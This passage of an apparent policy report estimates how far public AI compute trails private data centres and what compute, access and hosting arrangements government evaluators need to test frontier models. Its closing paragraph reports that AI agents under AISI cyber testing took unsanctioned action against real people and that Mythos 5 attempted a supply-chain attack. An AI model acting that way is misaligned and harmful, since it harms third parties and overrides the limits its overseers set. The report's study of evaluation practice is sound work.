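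The largest site has grown about 2.7-fold a year since early 2025, which is closer to the slower private growth rate. If Epoch AI's projected record for January 2028 is correct, growth since February 2025 will have averaged about 2.8-fold a year. So 4% is the better central estimate of the share, provided that public machines keep to their own trend. The share could be as low as 1% or as high as 12% at the ends of Pilz and colleagues' 90% intervals for the two growth rates.

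The public trend is the weakest part of the forecast. For that trend to continue, a government would need a machine with a 16-bit peak of 1.1×10^21 FLOP/s by March 2030. That is about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, the size of Colossus 2 now. Solstice, the largest machine planned for an American public site, would have less than a quarter of that speed with the chips originally announced.

A machine on the public trend would cost far more than normal public budgets allow. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of a large AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. New Carlisle has about 830,000 H100 equivalents on 1.04 gigawatts, and Colossus 2 has more capacity on less power, so a gigawatt now supports very roughly a million H100 equivalents. At that price, the public machine would cost about $48 billion. Better chips should reduce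 this to $15–20 billion by the end of the decade if speed per dollar keeps improving about 1.3-fold a year, as it has for the leading machines, compared with the $600 million spent on El Capitan.

### What could slow the companies down

The private trend may not last either. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated the growth of the leading machines to June 2030 and got a machine with these properties:

| Property | Colossus, March 2025 | Leading machine, June 2030 |
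|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | 2.0×10^20 | 2×10^22 |
| AI chips | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 MW | 9 GW |

The projection uses the 2.5-fold growth rate for leading machines of every kind. Using the rate for company-owned machines alone gives a faster leading machine, at about 2.9×10^22 FLOP/s by March 2030.

Chip supply looks sufficient. Pilz and colleagues estimate that factories could make 7.4 million to 144 million AI chips a year by 2030, so a machine with two million chips would use 1% to 27% of a year's output. The building would add about $90 billion to an already enormous cost, but the total is in line with existing plans. OpenAI had already announced up to $500 billion over four years for its Stargate project.

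Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint. They thought two gigawatts by 2028 was feasible, but that nine by 2030 would run into problems with permits, equipment and perhaps local opposition. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses.

Power has not slowed growth yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, faster than the yearly doubling behind the nine-gigawatt figure. If that pace continued from New Carlisle's 1.04 gigawatts, the record would reach about 17 gigawatts by March 2030. At current prices, a site that size would cost more than $700 billion, well above the figure for all of Stargate. Growth in power capacity at a single site will therefore probably slow before 2030, even if electricity is available.

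Finance may also become tighter. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. In August, Epoch AI concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the "immediate blocker" to growth. That is more reassuring for the companies' plans in 2027 than in 2030, when a single site could cost several times as much.

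Training runs could keep growing at the same pace even if the largest site grows more slowly, because companies can connect several sites for one run. Pilz and colleagues note reports that Google did this for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. If power limits push more developers to do this, El Capitan's successors will compare better with the largest single site but be no closer to the companies' actual training capacity.

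Forecasts beyond 2028 depend almost entirely on extrapolation. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Some of the largest sites of 2030 may therefore not appear in satellite images until 2028.

### The largest training run

El Capitan could deliver 1.4×10^26 FLOP to one run in 90 days. If the largest public machine kept to its trend for five years, the figure in March 2030 would be

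1.4×10^26 × 1.9^5 ≈ 3×10^27 FLOP

Whether that would be enough for the largest company training run depends on how large those runs become. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company machines were about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. If that ratio still held in 2025, El Capitan, with 22% of the leader's speed, should have easily managed any run that year.

Grok 4 doesn't fit, because its estimated 5×10^26 FLOP would take El Capitan about 330 days. Colossus itself would need about 73 days with 16-bit arithmetic, so it was only about 1.2 times as fast as a 90-day run required, or 2.5 times with 8-bit arithmetic. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the speed that the largest runs required grew 3.4-fold a year and the speed of company machines grew 3.0-fold, so the margin may already have been shrinking, although the difference in growth rates was not statistically significant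 (p = 0.18).

Anthropic's runs imply a much larger margin. A run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of its 2026 models needed, requires 3.2×10^19 FLOP/s to finish in 90 days. Colossus 2 has about 34 times that. The margin varies from almost nothing to more than thirtyfold, depending on which developer's run is used for comparison, though tenfold remains a reasonable middle assumption.

The next table compares possible sizes for the largest company run in March 2030. The third column is for a public machine that keeps to the 1.9-fold trend, and the fourth is for Solstice with its originally announced chips.

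| Assumption about the largest company run | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on a public machine on trend | Time on Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers stay at 10^26 | 1×10^26 | 3 days | 12 days |
| Runs reach Vladimir Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next one and stop growing | 1.5×10^27 | 40 days | 6 months |
| A run uses a tenth of the leading machine for 90 days | 9×10^27 | 8 months | 2.8 years |
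| Runs grow 2.7-fold a year from Grok 4 | 5×10^28 | nearly 4 years | 16 years |

If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, the result would be far larger, about 9×10^29 FLOP. That is ten times what the leading company machine could deliver in 90 days at 16-bit precision, even if company machines keep growing 2.7-fold a year. Training runs could reach that size only by lasting much longer, using lower precision or spreading over many sites, so the fivefold trend will probably slow.

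A public machine is unlikely to pass the absolute test under the middle assumption, though it could come within a factor of three. It would pass comfortably if developers keep finding cheaper ways to improve models than larger training runs. But Epoch AI projected in November 2025 that the largest run could use 2.5 million H100 equivalents within two years. Ninety days on that many chips would yield about 8×10^27 FLOP at 16 bits, more than twice the 2030 capacity of a public machine on trend. No run near that size is publicly known yet.

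### How many years behind?

Suppose that a company trains a model with C FLOP and that a public machine could deliver only C/G in the same time. G is the gap. Each year the public machine's capacity is multiplied by p, and better methods divide the compute needed for the same capability by a. After L years the public machine can deliver (C/G) × p^L, and the model now requires C/a^L. The public laboratory catches up with that model when the two are equal:

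(C / G) × p^L = C / a^L

so (p × a)^L = G, and

L = ln(G) / ln(p × a)

This extends the earlier formula for El Capitan, which assumed that the laboratory kept the same machine. With public growth of 1.9-fold a year, the lag in years is:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency (a) | G = 4.5 (March 2025) | G = 26 (4% share) | G = 72 (1.4% share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (new methods stay secret) | 2.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
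| 2 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

At the threefold rate, the public laboratory would be 0.9 years behind in March 2025 and 1.9 years behind in March 2030. The lag grows by about two and a half months a year, although the gap between the machines grows almost sixfold over those five years.

By the same formula, doubling the size of the public machine shortens the lag by ln(2) / ln(5.7), or less than five months. Keeping up with new methods matters much more. At a gap of 26, a laboratory whose staff can use each year's threefold improvement is 1.9 years behind, while one that adopts no new methods is 5.1 years behind. A government with weak staff could therefore trail one with a smaller machine and stronger staff.

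The formula favours the public laboratory in some ways. It leaves out the 90-day run and the experiments that precede it, and it assumes that public laboratories use their chips as efficiently as companies do. Achieving only half the company's utilisation, as the Apertus team roughly did on Alps, would add another five months.

The assumption of steady public growth is also generous, because public computing power does not grow between purchases (p = 1). Without a new machine, threefold efficiency gains each year would take 2.9 years to close today's roughly 25-fold gap. If new methods also stayed secret, El Capitan could never reproduce a model that was beyond it at the start.

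However, G can be smaller than the gap between the machines. If the company uses only a tenth of its machine for the final run and the laboratory uses all of its own, G falls from 26 to 2.6, and the lag falls from 1.9 years to about seven months.

### Three ways it could go

In the first scenario, both trends continue. The largest public machine reaches 1.1 million H100 equivalents by March 2030 but has only 4% of the speed of the leading private one. The private trend is plausible, but the public machine would cost at least $15 billion, and no civilian science agency has proposed spending that much of its own money on one.

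In the second scenario, the machines governments have announced arrive on time. The largest with a known speed are then Solstice, if it counts as public, and Japan's FugakuNEXT, which may not be ready by March. One of the American machines with no published chip count could be faster than expected, but the budgets for those machines make one the size of Solstice unlikely.

The third scenario is either a crash public programme or a sharp private slowdown. Washington has the beginnings of a crash programme. The Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" in its fiscal 2027 budget, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The plan is for government-owned data centers secure enough for the most sensitive intelligence, and a first fleet of AI supercomputers to fill them.

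At $44 billion a gigawatt, $29.5 billion would buy about 670,000 H100 equivalents, or 15 El Capitans. They could deliver 2×10^27 FLOP in 90 days if they were all on one site. But the Pentagon wants to build on several sites at once, and hardened buildings cost more than ordinary ones. If the largest site got a third of the total, it would be slightly smaller than Solstice.

The money was only a request, and it depended on Congress. The Pentagon's wider budget counted on $350 billion from reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. The military news site Defence Blog describes a $4.2 billion line for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" that relied entirely on reconciliation and had received nothing in the previous two years. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) counts two of the most ambitious AI directives in American history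 within two weeks that summer, but directives don't provide the money to buy chips.

Spy agencies may be further along. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reports that the White House approved a secret request for advanced AI chips. If all $9 billion went to computing hardware, it would buy roughly 300,000 H100 equivalents, or nearly seven El Capitans. If it also had to cover buildings and power, it would buy about 200,000. The world's largest publicly owned AI computing capacity could soon be classified, and outsiders might not know about it.

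The chips in such a programme would mostly run finished models. The Philadelphia Inquirer says the purpose is to let the agencies make full use of the latest models. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, made a similar case to congressional leaders, comparing "strategic compute" under government control to the national petroleum reserve. OpenAI has an interest because it supplies models that would run on those chips. The same chips could train a model, but the agencies would have to stop using them for intelligence work for three months.

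A private slowdown would help governments catch up only if they bought new machines during it. Suppose power or finance limited the largest site to five million H100 equivalents, the size that Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion and one of Microsoft's Fairwater sites to reach when complete. Solstice would then have 5% of the leader's capacity, only slightly more than El Capitan's share today. A public machine on the 1.9-fold trend would have 22%, the same share as in March 2025.

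The table shows the scenarios together, on the assumption that the largest company run uses a tenth of the largest site for 90 days. The last column shows how long efficiency would have to keep tripling each year before the same public machine could match that run's model in 90 days.

| Scenario in March 2030 | Largest public or mixed machine (FLOP/s) | Share of largest private site | Time to carry out the largest company run | Lag (years) |
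|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 1.1×10^21 | 4% | 8 months | 0.9 |
| Announced machines arrive, including Solstice | 2.5×10^20 | 0.9% | 2.8 years | 2.2 |
| Announced machines arrive, without Solstice | 1.5×10^20 | 0.5% | 4.7 years | 2.7 |
| Crash programme, all on one site | 6.6×10^20 | 2% | 13 months | 1.3 |
| Private sites stop at 5 million H100 equivalents, and Solstice arrives | 2.5×10^20 | 5% | 6 months | 0.6 |

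The second and third rows are the most realistic guide to current public plans, and they are worse for governments than if past trends continued. The crash programme does better than either, but even spending $29.5 billion on a single site would leave the government with about a fiftieth of the leader's speed if private growth continues.

### Should governments try to catch up?

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who moved from a public computing center to Microsoft, writes in *government's role in AI* that government "will never catch up". He blames weaker pressure from users, unstable budgets that make it hard to keep partners and staff, and a different sense of scale. He notes that fifty megawatts sounds large to a government but not to an AI company. New Carlisle now has about twenty times that capacity.

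*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), from Vanderbilt University's policy accelerator, takes the opposing view. It proposes that the US government own and run part of each layer of AI production. The government would build data centers, train models on them, organise public data and hire the experts to do it. These public systems would exist alongside private ones.

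Sitaraman and Pascal mainly argue that only a few companies can afford computing on this scale, and that a government relying on them for national security has little protection if their interests diverge from its own. They also argue that decades of outsourcing have left the government with so little expertise that it struggles even to judge what contractors offer. In-house staff would both build systems and make the government a better customer. On safety, they want public employees and independent researchers to be able to build frontier models themselves, because commercial incentives could lead companies to release models without enough testing.

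Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* answers the paper point by point. He objects mainly to the idea that the government can gain expertise by hiring. Competitive salaries would exceed the president's, and he doubts that ambitious engineers would stay in an organisation that works by consensus and has trouble removing poor performers. He considers it "not tractable" for the government to train its own frontier models for safety research, and recommends partnerships with the companies instead.

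Lockwood also questions whether public machines are reliable enough. He would like to see a leading government machine train a trillion-parameter model to completion, instead of running a few steps and publishing a paper. Two years later, the published record mostly supports his doubts. The largest model on Aurora was only a software test, and Apertus, which finished training, was less than a tenth of that size.

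He also raises a problem that larger budgets wouldn't solve. Public work can stop when Congress fails to pass a budget. A company would lose a great deal of money if its chips sat idle for weeks, and a shutdown in the middle of a 90-day training run would do similar damage to a public project, although a government could reduce the risk by paying for the run in advance.

Lockwood is probably right about the relative test, since none of the scenarios gives a government more than about 5% of the largest private site. His claim is less convincing as an argument that public training is pointless. He wrote before Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models had used, and a machine with 1% of the leader's speed may still be able to repeat runs of that size. Sitaraman and Pascal's goals of independence and in-house expertise also don't require the largest machine.

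The main disagreement is about staff. By the lag formula, a public laboratory with 4% of the leader's speed could stay about two years behind if Sitaraman and Pascal are right that a public mission will attract good people. If Lockwood is right, the laboratory will miss much of each year's progress, and the lag will be closer to five years. The Swiss project partly supports each side, since its engineers got better with practice but their second model was still well behind.

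They also differ less on procurement than on hiring. In comments on a Department of Energy programme, Lockwood (2024) recommended policies that avoid a long review before each one-off purchase, because such reviews stop the department from adapting to new technology. He accepted that the department would get less performance for its money. These policies would suit a public AI programme of the kind Sitaraman and Pascal want.

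Many governments have chosen something in between. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* summarises a later study of nine countries, which sorts their programmes into four types: outsourcing, networks of collaborators, fusion of state and company, and public options. Only a public option, in Sitaraman and Pascal's sense, necessarily adds to the computing power governments own. A country could therefore spend heavily on the other three and still own no frontier-scale machine in 2030.

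### Forecasts

These probabilities are this reference's own judgements, informed by the calculations above. "Public" excludes mixed-ownership machines unless the row includes them. Classified machines count only if their size becomes known, because otherwise nobody could check the result.

| Forecast | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The TOP500 includes a public machine with a higher 16-bit peak than El Capitan | November 2028 list | 85% |
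| Epoch AI lists a private site running at least 5 million H100 equivalents | 31 December 2028 | 65% |
| Argonne's proposed centre has 100,000 AI chips running | 31 December 2028 | 15% |
| The largest public machine has at least 1% of the H100 equivalents of the largest private site | 31 March 2030 | 45% |
| The largest public machine has at least 10% | 31 March 2030 | 5% |
| A public machine has a 90-day training capacity of at least 10^27 FLOP | 31 December 2030 | 25% |
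| A public or mixed-ownership machine has that capacity | 31 December 2030 | 40% |
| A laboratory completes a language model training run of at least 10^26 FLOP on a public machine | 31 December 2030 | 30% |
| A model trained on a public machine matches the best company model of two years earlier on most benchmarks they share | 31 December 2030 | 15% |

Performing 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation requires a 16-bit peak of about 3.2×10^20 FLOP/s, equal to that of seven El Capitans. Faster chips could let a government reach this level with a budget not much larger than today's, but most of the machines now on order will probably fall short. Full funding for the AI Arsenal would raise the forecast chance of a government reaching it by 2030 to about 50%, if the Pentagon disclosed the size of its machines.

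El Capitan already has the capacity for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but the forecast for an actual run is only 30% because a government would have to interrupt other work and assemble a team to attempt it. The last forecast is lower because a successor to Apertus 1.5 would need better data and methods as well as about fifteen times the compute.

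## How much compute does public evaluation need, and must the government own it?

A government can test a frontier model even if it can't train one. A large evaluation takes about 4×10^22 FLOP, which is 1/2,500 of the compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run, and El Capitan could do it in an afternoon. Governments already own enough hardware for most tests, or could rent it for a few hundred thousand dollars per test. They have more trouble getting full access to the models and hiring people who know how to test them.

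### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator sets a model 10,000 tasks, lets it attempt each one ten times and allows a million tokens per attempt. Suppose also that the model uses 200 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter per token, the evaluation needs

10,000 × 10 × 10^6 × 2 × 2×10^11 = 4×10^22 FLOP

A thousand H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 9.9×10^17 FLOP/s. They would achieve much less of it than in training, because a model writes its answer one token at a time and the chips spend most of their time fetching parameters from memory. At 10% utilisation the evaluation takes

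4×10^22 / (9.9×10^17 × 0.1) ≈ 4×10^5 seconds

or a little under five days. At the same utilisation, El Capitan would need two and a half hours and Britain's Isambard-AI about 21 hours.

The evaluation takes about 112,000 H100-hours, or $220,000 at the $2 an hour implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Tarre (2026), in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*, reports that the British government gave one start-up 500,000 chip-hours on Isambard-AI, enough for four such evaluations.

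The parameter count of 200 billion is the least certain input, because developers seldom publish the size of their models. The estimate is proportional to that count.

The machine also needs enough memory to hold all of a model's parameters, including those it doesn't use for a given token. Two trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each take up two terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill 25 chips, and the model also needs room for the text it is working on. The smallest practical set-up would be about four servers with eight chips each, so an evaluator can't test a model this size on a single server but doesn't need a supercomputer to hold it.

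### What raises the bill

A million tokens per attempt is too little for the hardest tests. Many of these now involve agents, models that work through a long task by running programs and reading the results. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. In one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded until the limit reached 30 million.

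A low token limit can make a model look much less capable than it is. AISI measures the length of a task by how long it would take a human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models on cyber tasks, that length rose from about two hours to 14 when the limit was raised from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a higher limit than older ones, so a fixed limit understates recent progress.

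Extra tokens improve scores on some tests much more than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt on seven benchmarks. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on a test of advanced mathematics, and all ten models that took the main set of cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million. On a software test, nearly doubling a large limit added only 0.3 points, and on a medical test no model improved much after 16,000 tokens.

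The worked example's token total is roughly in line with that study, which ran Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all seven benchmarks, with 470 tasks in total and five or ten attempts at each. If every attempt had used its full allowance, the study would have used 73 billion tokens, about three-quarters of the example's 100 billion. Real tests use far fewer tasks than the example but far longer attempts, and the two differences roughly cancel out.

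Longer tasks could upset that balance. AISI estimates that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. Running a hundred week-long tasks ten times each, at a billion tokens per attempt, would need ten times as much compute as the worked example.

Some tests require fine-tuning, a short period of further training that can bring out abilities a model doesn't show when simply asked. Fine-tuning takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory, because standard methods store about 16 bytes for each parameter, compared with one or two to run the model. A model with two trillion parameters would fill the memory of 400 H100s. Other methods avoid most of this memory use by training only a small set of added parameters. Reinforcement learning takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning because the model has to attempt many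 tasks before the trainer can reward its successes.

Interpretability research, which looks for the causes of a model's behaviour in its internal calculations, strains storage more than chips. Running ten billion tokens through the example model takes only 4×10^21 FLOP. But if the model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 numbers per token, recording every number at 16 bits would fill 32 petabytes, so researchers would have to keep only a sample.

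Retraining a model to check its developer's claims takes far more compute than running it, as the table shows. The table's figures are based on 10% utilisation for running a model and 40% for training one.

| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | 1.2×10^21 | 50 minutes | about a minute |
| Seven benchmarks at their full token limits | 2.9×10^22 | 3.4 days | 1.8 hours |
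| The worked example | 4×10^22 | 4.7 days | 2.5 hours |
| Reinforcement learning on 100 billion tokens of attempts | 1.6×10^23 | 8 days | 4.4 hours |
| A hundred week-long tasks, ten attempts each | 4×10^23 | 47 days | 25 hours |
| Repeating 1% of a 10^26 training run | 10^24 | 29 days | 16 hours |
| Repeating the whole run | 10^26 | 8 years | 66 days |

Only the last row needs a machine on the scale of El Capitan. Even then, an inspector could learn a good deal by repeating a short stretch of the training run between two saved copies of the model and comparing the results. The developer would have to hand over those copies, its training data and its code, and would probably resist this more than any ordinary test.

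### What evaluations have cost

Most published evaluations are cheap and much smaller than the worked example. The cheapest benchmark in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) averaged $13 per evaluation, though the leaderboard's benchmarks differ in cost by orders of magnitude. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of about $800 for testing one agent on eight benchmarks. In *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over a benchmark of software problems that include images costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models.

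*Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test, used about 1,000 runs and 150 million tokens for each of seven models, at a reported cost of $50 to $500 per model. The higher figures look too low, because at the prices and token counts given for Claude Haiku 4.5, the most expensive of the seven, the test would cost about $1,050, which is twice the reported amount but still trivial for a government.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, has the best figures for demanding government tests. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600, and the 100,000 attempts in the worked example would cost $1 million.

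Those prices also suggest that the compute figures for agents are too high. An attempt that used all 50 million tokens cost at most $1.20 per million, less than half the price *Risky-Bench* lists for text sent to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The price is probably this low because an agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step. AISI counts those tokens each time, but the provider can store most of the earlier calculation and charge little for reusing it. Long agent tasks could therefore need several times less computation than the rule of two operations per parameter implies.

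An agency that tested all five versions of twelve models a year would run 60 evaluations. If each were the size of the worked example, together they would need about 770 H100s running all year, which would cost $13 million to rent.

Evaluators can avoid some of this by stopping early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a program that ends a test once further attempts would barely change the estimate. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without changing the scores. A 57% cut would bring the yearly bill to under $6 million. The savings may be smaller on tests of dangerous abilities, where a single rare success can matter most. The program requires more data when a model's estimated success rate is below 1%.

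### What public evaluators have

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a budget of about $15 million, according to IFP. Two-thirds of that is its 2026 appropriation, and the rest comes from a government technology loan. A full programme of 60 large evaluations would therefore use up nearly all of CAISI's money, though the compute would be a small expense for an AI company.

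IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a basic version of its assigned work and $84 million for all of it. Staff account for most of the larger sum. IFP sets compute at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or roughly $5.7 million, enough to rent chips for about 25 evaluations like the worked example. IFP calculates that if America spent the same share of its government budget on AI evaluation as Britain does, it would spend $850 million, more than fifty times what CAISI has.

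The White House's 2027 budget request for NIST would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026) puts the new total at $28 million. NIST expected the increase to raise the number of published test reports from four to eight in 2027, and to 12 a year by 2029. Only $1.8 million of the increase is for equipment. At the $60,000 per chip implied by Argonne's plans, that would buy about 30 chips, enough to hold one copy of a very large model. CAISI evidently doesn't plan to do most of its testing on its own machines.

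Congress was still considering the request in June. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

CAISI has better access to frontier models than its budget would suggest. NIST (2026) lists agreements with three frontier developers that let CAISI test models before and after release. The developers also waive their terms of service so that CAISI staff can try to break the models' safeguards, something that could get an ordinary customer banned. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

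AISI is the most active public evaluator, judging by its published work. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Its 2026 updates include tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a partnership with Microsoft, and a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. AISI describes its tests in much more detail than its hardware, but its typical costs per attempt don't suggest it needs a large machine of its own.

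Reliable figures for the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the European Commission, are harder to find. Europe has the hardware, since JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, could run the worked example in about five hours. But JUPITER belongs to EuroHPC JU and its German partners, so the AI Office would have to arrange time on it.

### Access through an interface or to the weights

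How much testers can learn about a model depends on the access its developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. With black-box access, testers send questions to the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. With white-box access, testers can examine all the internal calculations and fine-tune the model.

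Outside evaluators usually get black-box access. That is enough to find many dangerous abilities, especially if the developer turns off safety filters and supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. But if black-box testers don't find an ability, they can't be confident that it is absent. Deeper access can also save compute, because testers who can see the probability of a right answer don't have to estimate it from many attempts.

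Evaluators often lack time as much as access. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo, a private evaluator, had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 1,000 H100s, that is enough time to run one evaluation like the worked example, but not to repeat it if something goes wrong. More chips would help a little, but staff would still have to design the tests, fix faults and interpret the results in the same few days.

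In Europe, the main guide is a code of practice that AI companies can sign. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the three levels of access to the code's phrases, with black-box access as "best practice" and white-box access as "more innovative".

American policy has come to give the government more time to test models, but it discloses less about the results. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Participating developers are asked to give the government a qualifying model up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Officials finalized the tests in August but gave few details, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests,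 White House official says* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Even a cooperative developer may not give access to every agency that needs its model, and more government chips would not fix that. IFP reports that the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

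### Company models on government machines

The clearest example of a company's model running on a public supercomputer is at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, which has Nvidia GH200 chips, and Microsoft was to help install the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network, where it serves the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. By late August, Venado was running OpenAI's o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

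This shows that a leading developer will let its weights leave its own data centres if the government can protect them. But an agency that wants to test a model before release can't wait several months for an installation. OpenAI had released o3 in April and GPT-5 in early August, so the model on Venado was already a generation old when the laboratory announced it.

Venado wasn't set up as a test site either. The NNSA, which oversees the weapons laboratories, describes the purpose as speeding up national security research (NNSA, 2025). Staff can inspect or alter model weights on a government machine only if the contract allows it. Los Alamos National Laboratory had already worked with OpenAI to assess the reasoning of an earlier model, o1, before the two agreed to install a model on Venado.

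### Owning, leasing, renting or borrowing

An agency can run its tests on a machine the government owns, on one it leases and keeps in a secure building, on reserved chips in a commercial cloud, or on the developer's servers. The table compares these four options for a test the size of the worked example.

| Arrangement | Independence from developers | Secrecy | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
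| Owned machine | high | highest, if isolated | low on an existing machine, about $24 million for a new one | hours on an existing machine, a year or more to buy one |
| Leased machine | high | high | fixed payments for the whole term | probably months to install |
| Reserved cloud | lower if the cloud company also makes models | moderate to high | about $220,000 per test | days, if the chips are free |
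| Developer's servers | lowest | the developer may see the questions | whatever the developer charges | immediate |

The $24 million would buy about 400 Blackwell chips at Argonne's price, which together would match the 16-bit speed of 1,000 H100s. Whether the purchase is worthwhile depends on how often the agency would use the chips. Renting the same capacity for eight large tests a year would cost $1.8 million annually, so the purchase would take 13 years to pay for itself, far longer than the chips would stay useful. At 60 tests a year, it would take less than two years, before counting electricity and staff.

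Government ownership of the computers makes most sense for work that nobody else should see. AISI argued in 2024 that state evaluators can use national security knowledge that private evaluators lack. Tests built on classified knowledge of weapons and fine-tuning with secret data shouldn't run on a company's servers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* listed secure fine-tuning methods among the tools the institute might develop. Ownership also suits tests of foreign models whose weights anyone can download, because the agency can search them for hidden faults without the developer knowing.

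A government that already owns a scientific supercomputer can get these benefits without buying another, but scheduling is difficult. The US programme that allocates time on Frontier and Aurora takes four months to review proposals, while an evaluator may have only a week. The agency would need a standing right to use a few per cent of the machine at short notice. El Capitan could run the worked example 60 times in less than a week.

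Leasing is best for an agency that needs an isolated machine for two or three years but doesn't want to be left with old chips. It costs more than borrowing time on an existing machine and takes longer than using a cloud, so it is worth considering mainly where the government has no suitable machine of its own.

Cloud capacity suits public evaluation because demand for testing is uneven. Developers often release several models within weeks and then none for a while. The US government already does some of its testing this way. CAISI supports USAi, a secure cloud platform where federal agencies try out AI models, according to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*. Using the cloud can create a conflict of interest, since Microsoft and Google sell cloud computing and also make models that CAISI tests. An agency can reduce the conflict by testing each company's models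 on another company's cloud, but the developer would then have to trust a competitor with its weights.

For a model that isn't yet public, the developer's own servers are usually the only quick option, because the weights don't have to be moved and the evaluator can start as soon as the developer opens an account. The 1,000 H100s in the example would be less than 0.1% of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let outsiders study a model's internal calculations without being able to copy its weights, so testers could also get grey-box or even white-box access this way.

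Testing a model on hardware the government doesn't control requires trusting the developer. The developer may be able to read the test questions and train later models on them, and the evaluator can't easily confirm that the model under test is the one customers will get. The agency can forbid both practices by contract and run its most sensitive tests only on a government machine. Technical solutions such as secure enclaves can also hide the evaluator's data from the developer and the developer's weights from the evaluator, but Charnock and colleagues think these need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at a large scale.

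None of the four arrangements guarantees a safe test. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on), and AISI tightened its own security. To prevent such incidents, the evaluator has to secure the computers where an agent runs its programs, wherever the model itself is hosted.

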